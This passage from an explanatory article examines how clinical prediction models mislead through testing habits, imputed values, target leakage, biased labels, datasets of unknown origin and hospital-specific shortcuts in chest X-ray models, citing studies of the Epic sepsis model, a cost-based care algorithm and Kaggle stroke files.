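The results for sodium are the most consistent. In all three versions, risk is low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, rises above it, and starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Water and electrolyte replacement also becomes more common at 150, so treatment is a plausible cause of the fall in risk.

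If doctors start an effective treatment at a threshold, risk should drop once patients cross it, but some of the steps go up. In the pneumonia data, risk jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, and the paper takes this as a sign that doctors follow a protocol. An upward jump requires a harmful treatment, a decision to withhold care (plausible for the separate step at age 80) or a cause unrelated to treatment.

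The team's claims became more cautious before publication. The first preprint, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (2022), says that round-number cut-offs "produce statistically sub-optimal decisions". The 2025 paper presents the odd shapes as a tool for exploring data. It says that only prospective studies in various medical settings can establish that the thresholds cause worse outcomes.

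### When the order predicts more than the result

Testing habits can leave patterns in the records. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of intensive-care patients that researchers first thought was biological. It later turned out to come at least partly from staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

Agniel and colleagues' Boston study found that the timing of test orders often predicted survival better than the results did. Their main example is the white blood cell count. Three years after the test, 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am were alive, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Analyzing hospital inpatients and outpatients separately explained only part of the difference.

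A test order can also be a sign of good health. For 22 of the 272 tests, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Agniel and colleagues list creatinine, urea nitrogen and sodium among the tests whose timing predicted survival better than their values did. Their models were deliberately simple and covered everyone the two hospitals treated, so the result may not carry over to intensive care, where staff draw much of the blood on a fixed schedule.

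Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes from what doctors do. They gave a neural network basic facts about each patient and admission, plus the first day's billing charges, from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The charges showed, for example, that someone had ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not its result.

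| Outcome | AUROC from charges | Published AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough, because the published models used different patients, came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. Charges also include drugs and procedures, which can reveal how ill someone is. Even so, a model with no vital signs or test results performed nearly as well as models that had both. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model has to beat these scores before anyone can claim that doctors learn something from it that they do not already suspect. They think weaker models could be useful for planning staff and beds.

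They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal, so the doctor rules the condition out. The model still predicts a high risk because the test order is in the record, and the doctor may then look for a problem that isn't there.

Reviewers could easily miss this defect, because a graph in which a troponin order raises the risk of death looks medically sensible. A better check is to train a second model on the orders alone and see how much of the accuracy remains. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

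### Missing values that someone filled in

When nobody orders a test, the record has a gap. Many training methods cannot handle gaps, so developers fill them in, often with the average of the recorded values. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, used EBMs to study how filling gaps affects a model.

Chen and colleagues' clearest example is the P/F ratio, the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low ratio means the lungs are working badly. In the oldest MIMIC data, 60% of patients had no recorded ratio and were assigned the average of the rest, 323.6. The model's risk curve has a sharp notch at that value. Chen and colleagues explain that doctors rarely measure the ratio in patients who seem to be breathing well, so a large group of fairly healthy people were assigned 323.6.

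The error barely reduces the model's accuracy, because the low prediction is right for most patients recorded at that value. It is wrong for the few whose measured ratio really is about 323 and whose lungs are impaired. To fix this, the developers have to give missing values a separate code, such as −1, and retrain the model. Editing the curve would not work, because both groups of patients have the same recorded value but need different predictions.

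The heart-rate problem in the pneumonia data was easier to fix because missing values already had their own code, 0. The model added 0.22 to the log-odds for normal heart rates, where it had no data, and subtracted 0.04 for a rate of 0. Chen and colleagues replaced the curve between 38 and 125 with a flat line at about the model's value for a rate of 0.

More advanced ways of filling in missing values can make a defect harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried two that estimate a missing value from the patient's other data or from similar patients. Both spread the filled-in P/F ratios over a wide range below 800, which lowered the predicted risk for many patients with poor lung function and left no obvious notch. Chen and colleagues say these estimates are too low because the true values were probably near 1,000. That is doubtful, because a healthy person breathing ordinary air has an oxygen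 pressure of about 95 mmHg, which gives a ratio of about 450 when divided by 0.21, the fraction of oxygen in air. Recorded ratios near 1,000 may themselves be errors. The explanation of the notch at 323.6 does not depend on whether the true values were near 1,000.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for unusually sharp bends in a curve at the average value. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous inputs, including heart rate, which had a small spike they had not noticed by eye.

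*Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024), a survey of clinicians, recommends models that accept missing values directly, so that none have to be invented. Such a model learns a separate risk for "not measured", which is accurate only while doctors keep the same testing habits. If a hospital began to measure the P/F ratio only when a patient was too unstable for other checks to be reliable, "measured" and "not measured" would no longer indicate the same risks as in the training data.

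## Hospital risk scores with leaked answers and wrong targets

A doctor's orders only suggest the outcome, but some inputs reveal it, such as a diagnosis of brain death in a model that predicts death in hospital. This fault in the inputs is called leakage. A wrong target is a fault in the label, so a model can have a wrong target even when every input is available at the time of prediction.

Leaked answers and wrong targets require different tests. If a model depends on leaked information, its score falls when testers withhold data that would not be available at the time of prediction. A wrong target does not lower the score, because the test patients have the same faulty label as the training patients. To find a wrong target, reviewers have to compare the predictions with a separate measure of what the hospital cares about.

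### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and patients do better if antibiotics and fluids start early. Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay. It alerts staff when the score, which runs from 0 to 100, reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. The model is a form of logistic regression, and Epic trained it on records from three health care organisations.

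Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63, which Wong and colleagues call substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to a review, *Transforming sepsis management*, the model produced about 109 alerts per true case in that test. The University of Michigan, where the researchers worked, had already switched off the alerts in April 2020 because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

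Epic disputed the 2021 study, and part of the disagreement was about the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not very meaningful to patients or hospitals. Both sides' figures could be right, because a model can predict billing codes well but sepsis badly.

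The model also had a leakage problem. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for suspected sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria. An alert triggered by that prescription is no use to the doctor who wrote it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well the model did before doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the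 criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The results in the bottom row are no better than guessing. To catch 20% of the cases with only 5% of its flags correct, the model must have flagged about 15,000 stays, or roughly one in five. Patients who went on to develop sepsis were therefore no more likely to be flagged than anyone else.

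Leakage explains only part of the fall. Less data is available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On these figures, about 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop would have happened even without orders as inputs, and the remaining 0.06 could come from its reliance on what doctors had done.

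The method may also lower both models' measured performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of those without sepsis stayed for more than 86 hours, which gave each model more chances to give them a high risk score. This could be why Epic's model appears slightly worse than chance.

The researchers needed the model's time-stamped scores and the hospital's orders, which Michigan had because it was using the model. They did not need the formula. Antibiotics on the list of inputs were reason for suspicion, and Kamran and colleagues cite a 2021 news article that had already suggested the model's variables might explain its failures. But no one could tell from the list how much of the accuracy would disappear.

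An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

### Epic's second version

According to EHRIntelligence, Epic released a new version in November 2022 in response to the critical evaluations. The new version combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a research definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage as well as a culture and antibiotics.

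Wong also led the largest test so far. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each retrained the new version. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. When the team counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold that caught 60% of the cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

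As noted in the study, these hospitals were using the alerts, so the model could help make its own predictions come true. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and both orders count towards the Sepsis-3 label. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring.

A silent test avoids the problem, because staff never see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system, with an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test. The model's inputs still include medication and procedures, so it still uses information about clinicians'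 actions.

Easy cases also helped raise the AUROC to 0.89. About two-thirds of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

Whether a model is judged per patient or per prediction matters just as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently, without local retraining, during 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine. When they judged each patient once, by the highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-prediction figures probably matter more to a nurse who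 receives the alerts.

The new label is better than billing codes, but it still depends on what doctors do, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated. It may also mark onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicted that time perfectly could still send its alert after a good doctor would have started treatment.

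None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new version saves lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Leakage measured in steps

The sepsis studies could not retrain Epic's original model without the suspect inputs, but researchers who work with public data can do this with their own models. Many groups have trained models to detect heart disease from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and dozens of their papers report an AUROC of about 0.89. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examines where that figure comes from.

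The study used data on 442,067 people from the 2022 survey, 25,108 of whom said a doctor had diagnosed them with a heart attack. It trained ten kinds of model to identify those people, from logistic regression to large networks that other teams had already trained on many different tables. With all 39 inputs, every model scored between 0.891 and 0.893.

Two of the inputs were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis, or order that scan, because a patient has had a heart attack. Without the two inputs, every model lost about 0.05, and all ten finished between 0.840 and 0.844. Bin Tareaf and colleagues then made further cuts, with these results for the EBM, the glass-box model:

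| Inputs the model could use | Number of inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.893 |
| Without heart disease diagnosis and chest scan | 37 | 0.843 |
| Without past stroke as well | 36 | 0.835 |
| Only facts that need no clinician, such as age, weight and smoking | 15 | 0.823 |

The AUROC understates the loss. Heart attacks are rare in the survey, so the AUROC depends mostly on the many healthy people whom any model ranks low. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of true cases among the people a model flags, fell from 0.42 to 0.26 when the first two inputs were removed.

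Neither a more powerful model nor a more readable one protected against the leak. The EBM, the readable model, scored as well as the others with the leaked inputs. Its graph would presumably show that angina raises the probability of a heart attack, which any cardiologist would accept. To spot the problem, the cardiologist would have to ask when the patient received the angina diagnosis, which the graph doesn't show.

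The survey has no dates either, so it is debatable which inputs count as leaks. Angina often comes before a heart attack, and a model that predicts future attacks could properly use it. Some of the remaining 37 inputs may also leak, because people who have had a heart attack may stop smoking, rate their health lower and see a doctor more often. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that the line could reasonably be drawn elsewhere and that the date of the last check-up still carries some of this information. The 0.05 drop therefore reflects only the removal of the two most obviously suspect inputs. It may understate the total leakage, or overstate it for people whose angina came first.

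Removing the leaked inputs gives a more realistic score but doesn't fix the label, which records whether a doctor has told the respondent that they had a heart attack. Anyone who can answer the survey can answer that question directly, so a model isn't needed to predict it. A screening model would be useful if it found undiagnosed heart attacks or predicted future ones, but the survey records neither and leaves out everyone who died.

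Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested their models, without the two leaked inputs, on 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, and the AUROC fell by less than 0.002. A model that used the angina diagnosis would probably have passed this test too, since doctors were still diagnosing angina in people with heart attacks in 2023. Testing on later data failed to reveal a leak in a published model of high blood pressure, which scored very high on patients from the following year. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos, 2021), a comment on the paper, later pointed out the leak.

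The survey researchers needed no permission from a hospital or a company. Before training any models, they sorted the inputs by risk of leakage, which required only reading the questionnaire. They needed the data only to measure the effect of leakage.

### Diagnosis codes from the same admission

The name of an input in a hospital record may not show when it was entered. Hospitals describe each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders usually assign these codes for billing after the patient has gone home, with no record of when a doctor made the diagnosis. In a research dataset, however, the codes appear beside the admission date and the first blood pressure, as if they had been known from the start of the stay.

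Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for predicting events within a hospital stay used diagnostic codes from the same stay. They also trained their own models to predict death in hospital, using the records of 180,640 patients. The models were highly accurate, and the codes for brain death and palliative care were among the most important.

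Someone who reads "brain death" on a list of inputs will see the problem at once. The problem is harder to see with a code for kidney failure, because kidney failure is a real risk factor that the patient may have had on arrival or developed on the last day. Only someone who knows how the hospital produces its codes can tell that this code would be missing or different when a doctor wanted a prediction.

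To spot a leak, the reader sometimes needs the label's definition as well as the list of inputs. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, examines public datasets in which a rule turns a person's questionnaire answers into the label. Models trained on those answers just learn the rule. Questions about behaviour are sensible inputs for an autism model, so the list of inputs alone would raise no suspicion.

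### A care-management score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these tools.

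The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. At the academic hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

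Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

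The algorithm predicted cost, as it was designed to, about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests several reasons, including poverty, distance from care, discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

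Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A team that judged the two models by cost would therefore have chosen the cost model, even though it had the larger bias.

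The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which aren't available to a model in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

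Doctors had the chance to correct the scores but hardly did. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions within the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the figures are also consistent with doctors having corrected none of it.

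The input list would have misled a reviewer because it did not include race. The label definition, which was not secret, was more informative. Yet the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs, so specialists had already considered this target and found it reasonable. It partly was, because the programme was meant to save money. A reviewer would have objected only if they also knew that American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, which researchers had reported for at least two decades.

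That knowledge would have been enough to predict the direction of the error, but measuring its size required data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and independent measures of health for the same patients. The US Federal Trade Commission included the study in its 2020 PrivacyCon event.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. The Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients despite being sicker, so a model trained on diagnoses may still underestimate Black patients' needs. Laboratory results are a useful check, but they too exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

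## Stroke and diabetes models built on data of unknown origin

Epic's alerts and the care-management scores were based on data from real patients. Developers can also train a model on a table downloaded from the internet without knowing whether its rows describe real people. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, came across this problem while looking for data for his research.

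His search led him to Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload a dataset and users compete to build the best model on it. Google owns the site, which has over 550,000 datasets and 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. In Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, Gibson recalls looking repeatedly for where the health data came from and finding no information.

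Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of the most popular files. One has just over 5,000 rows, with columns for age, blood sugar, body mass index, smoking, marital status and whether the person had a stroke. The other has 100,000 rows and is for predicting diabetes. The team found 125 studies whose authors had built clinical prediction models on one or both files. (Many press reports give 124, the figure in the February 2026 preprint.)

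### Nine questions without an answer

The team checked the two files against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what papers about prediction models should report. The files scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026). Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

*Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, ERR Novaator's Estonian summary of a *Nature* news story, reports that a Spanish data scientist uploaded the stroke file and described its source as confidential. An Indian data engineer uploaded the diabetes file and declined to name the source, citing privacy rules. Privacy is a good reason to leave out patients' names, but naming a hospital or survey rarely identifies anyone in a table of 100,000 people.

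### Why the records look odd

The 100,000 people in the diabetes file have only 18 different blood sugar values between them. Laboratories usually report blood sugar to the nearest milligram per decilitre, so a range from 80 to 300 would allow 221 values. A group that large should include most of them. Retraction Watch also reports thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, although real medical records usually have gaps.

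None of these oddities proves that someone made up the data. A hospital might have rounded the blood sugar values before releasing them, and with such coarse values, two real people can easily have identical rows. Complete data can also be genuine. A diabetes file in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, another public archive, has no missing values, and it comes from the same American telephone survey used for the heart-attack models described earlier. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that the two Kaggle files are authentic. This is a weaker claim than fabrication, but it is reason enough not to use the files for patients.

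Duplicate rows can inflate a model's test results even if the patients are real. When developers randomly put 70% of the rows in the training set and 30% in the test set, the two copies of a duplicated row have a 42% chance of being split between the sets (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The model can then predict the outcome in the test copy correctly because it memorized the training copy.

### From a download to a clinic

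The 125 studies had authors from 32 countries. According to The Medical Republic, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Most of the articles had no ethics statement, which a study of real patients would normally need.

Several papers gave a source for the stroke data, but the sources differed. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, and others named clinical volunteers, electronic records from the consultancy McKinsey, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may have copied a description from an earlier paper, but the descriptions can't all be true of the same file.

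A detailed description of a dataset can also omit where the data came from. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, published in *PLOS One*, gives the stroke file's web address, the number of people who die of stroke worldwide, and a table of each column's name and type, such as decimal for age. It does not say who the people in the file are.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the 125 studies' models had reached clinical practice. A medical device patent cites one of the models, possibly one of those three. Eleven more became computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators among them were still publicly available when The Medical Republic reported on the study.

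The evidence of clinical use seems to come largely from the developers' own papers. One article said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another claimed its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third said its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. Authors who were wrong about the source of their data could also be exaggerating their model's clinical use. ERR Novaator also mentions a hospital in Spain, and says that none of the diabetes models was known to be in clinical use.

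Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed that any of these models led to a wrong diagnosis. This is weak reassurance, because finding such an error would require knowing which patients received a prediction, what their doctors did with it and what happened to them afterwards.

The models also spread through the 86 review articles that cite them. Barnett describes this as a kind of laundering, because few readers of a review check the original data. Such reviews can depend heavily on Kaggle. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review that may not be one of the 86, included ten studies that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries.

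### Retractions and defences

*Nature* reported on the preprint on 15 April 2026. That month *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper built on one of the files, because its authors could not show where the data came from or whether they were accurate. The paper's corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, had defended using the dataset on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, by citing 25 other articles that used it. But those articles contained no more information about its source than he had. Gibson told Retraction Watch that he had little sympathy for anyone who thought the data were real, because they had skipped the basic checks.

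M. Karpagam, an Indian computer engineer, offered a better defence. She said that developers often use public datasets to test their software, that her team had not planned to draw clinical conclusions, and that they had not known the data were artificial. Developers can use invented data to check that a program runs or that one method is faster than another, but not to measure how accurate a model will be for patients. Most of the 125 studies made recommendations that assumed their models would be accurate.

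Kaggle took a similar position. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site allows artificial data, that such datasets are for development and benchmarking and not for medical decisions, and that Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe their data. Kaggle left the two files up because they broke no rules.

By May, *Scientific Reports* had retracted three papers and was investigating three more. Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, and MDPI had each published 11 of the flagged papers, and Elsevier nine. All three publishers said they were investigating or would do so. According to a June retraction notice that names both files, their "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed". Smut Clyde (2026) quotes the notice in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, a scathing blog post about the wider trade in such papers. On 10 July, QUT put the number of retractions at seven, about one in 18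 of the studies, although Barnett and Gibson had asked for a formal warning on every study.

The stroke file remained online, and researchers continued to use it. In early July, researchers justified using the dataset in a new preprint by saying that more than 100 articles had used it, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. They took that figure from Barnett's work on why nobody should use the dataset.

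### The celebrity photographs

The dataset that Kaggle removed was a separate collection of photographs, supposedly of 1,024 different people with drooping faces, which can be a sign of stroke. Barnett and Gibson found several pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, some of them repeated, along with infants and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. According to Smut Clyde, the uploader had said he collected the pictures from Google Images for an experiment in generating new ones.

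In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on a model for detecting strokes in real time, which was trained on this collection. Gibson found the paper by searching Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke". The journal added a warning to the paper after Retraction Watch asked about it in May, and retracted it on 29 June.

Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but that had no effect. He then used a reverse image search to match four of the photographs, some apparently of a minor, to an old article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained about copyright, and Kaggle had taken the collection down by July. By then, at least two other papers published in 2026 had used it.

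### A sensible model of nobody

Anyone who looked at the photographs could see the problem. It is harder to tell that a table of patient records is invented, and a model trained on invented records may look better to a clinician than one trained on real ones.

Suppose a teacher writes a program that invents 5,000 people for a class exercise. Textbooks say that age and high blood pressure raise the risk of stroke, so the program decides who has one with this formula:

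log-odds = −7 + 0.07 × age + 0.5 × high blood pressure (1 for yes, 0 for no)

The formula gives an invented 80-year-old with high blood pressure a 29% chance of a stroke, and an invented 40-year-old without it a 1.5% chance. A student who downloads the file and fits a logistic regression will recover weights close to the formula's own, which are 0.07 per year of age and 0.5 for high blood pressure. The model will also do well on the held-out test set, because the same formula generated those patients.

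A doctor who inspects the model will see that risk rises with age and blood pressure, as it should. But the 29% risk estimate comes only from the numbers the teacher picked. If the true risk for such patients is 5%, the estimate will frighten many of them and may lead doctors to prescribe them drugs they don't need.

Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. People who invent patients usually start from medical knowledge, so their data may contain no such contradictions. A glass-box model could still help, because the data has only 18 distinct blood sugar values and a reviewer might notice that the model's risk curve has very few steps. Counting the distinct values in the column would reveal the same problem in seconds, without training a model.

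External validation on real patients would probably show that the predicted probabilities are wrong, but it requires the kind of data the developers lacked. Gibson told The Medical Republic that collecting data takes a lot of time and money, which makes a ready-made file attractive.

### What to ask before opening the model

The missing information in the Kaggle files suggests what a reviewer should ask first:

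- Who collected the data, and can that hospital, survey or research group confirm it? The name of the person who uploaded the file is not enough.
- Which people are in the data, from what place and years, and who was left out?
- Why did someone collect the data, and under what ethical approval?
- How did someone measure each input, and who decided on the label?
- What happened to the data before the download? Someone may have filled in gaps, rounded values, copied rows or generated the whole table.

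Real inputs can also have unverified labels. Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* describes a Kaggle collection of children's photographs from autism-related websites. Nobody had verified which children were autistic, yet more than 90 papers used the collection. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* reported on more than a dozen papers that seem to have used fingerprint images with no record of the owners' blood types.

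When answers exist, a reviewer can often find them quickly. The page for the UCI survey file states that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for it, that each row is one participant, and that ages were grouped into bands. It also links to the original survey. A second diabetes file in the UCI repository lists the rules for including a hospital stay and names the paper that introduced the data.

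Authors who cannot find out where their data came from can say so. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its authors could not tell whether their 1,000 public records came from real patients, and it treats the data as a benchmark for methods. A hospital that reads this knows not to rely on the model's accuracy. One of the stroke papers also admits that it lacked information about the source of its data, but it still makes clinical recommendations.

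The conflicting accounts of the stroke file show that written answers can be false, so a reviewer should try to trace the data to an organisation that can vouch for them. Felix Ritchie, who developed a widely used framework for access to sensitive data, proposes a public register of validated datasets. Barnett's team plans to check 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the stroke and diabetes files are typical.

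A known origin doesn't make a dataset suitable for every purpose. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease models and found that 60 used the same 400-patient public file or a copy of it. Another ten used other public benchmarks. The models in all 70 detected disease that patients already had, so none would help a clinic predict who would develop it later.

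## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital, the equipment or the treatment

Unlike the Kaggle files, the large public collections of chest X-rays have a known origin. ChestX-ray14, for example, contains 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, all from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. A program extracted its 14 labels, such as pneumonia, from the radiologists' written reports. But images of known origin can still contain signs of the hospital, the equipment or the treatment that a model can use as shortcuts.

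An image model has no list of inputs for a reviewer to read, so researchers have to find its shortcuts by comparing its scores across hospitals and patient groups, or by changing the images and seeing how its predictions change.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

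The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but in only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling program also counted reports as positive when they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

| AUROC of a network trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both sets pooled | Indiana |
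|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score could be higher because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, while four in five of the other images came from NIH. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In most of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH, so a model could rank them correctly just by placing Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

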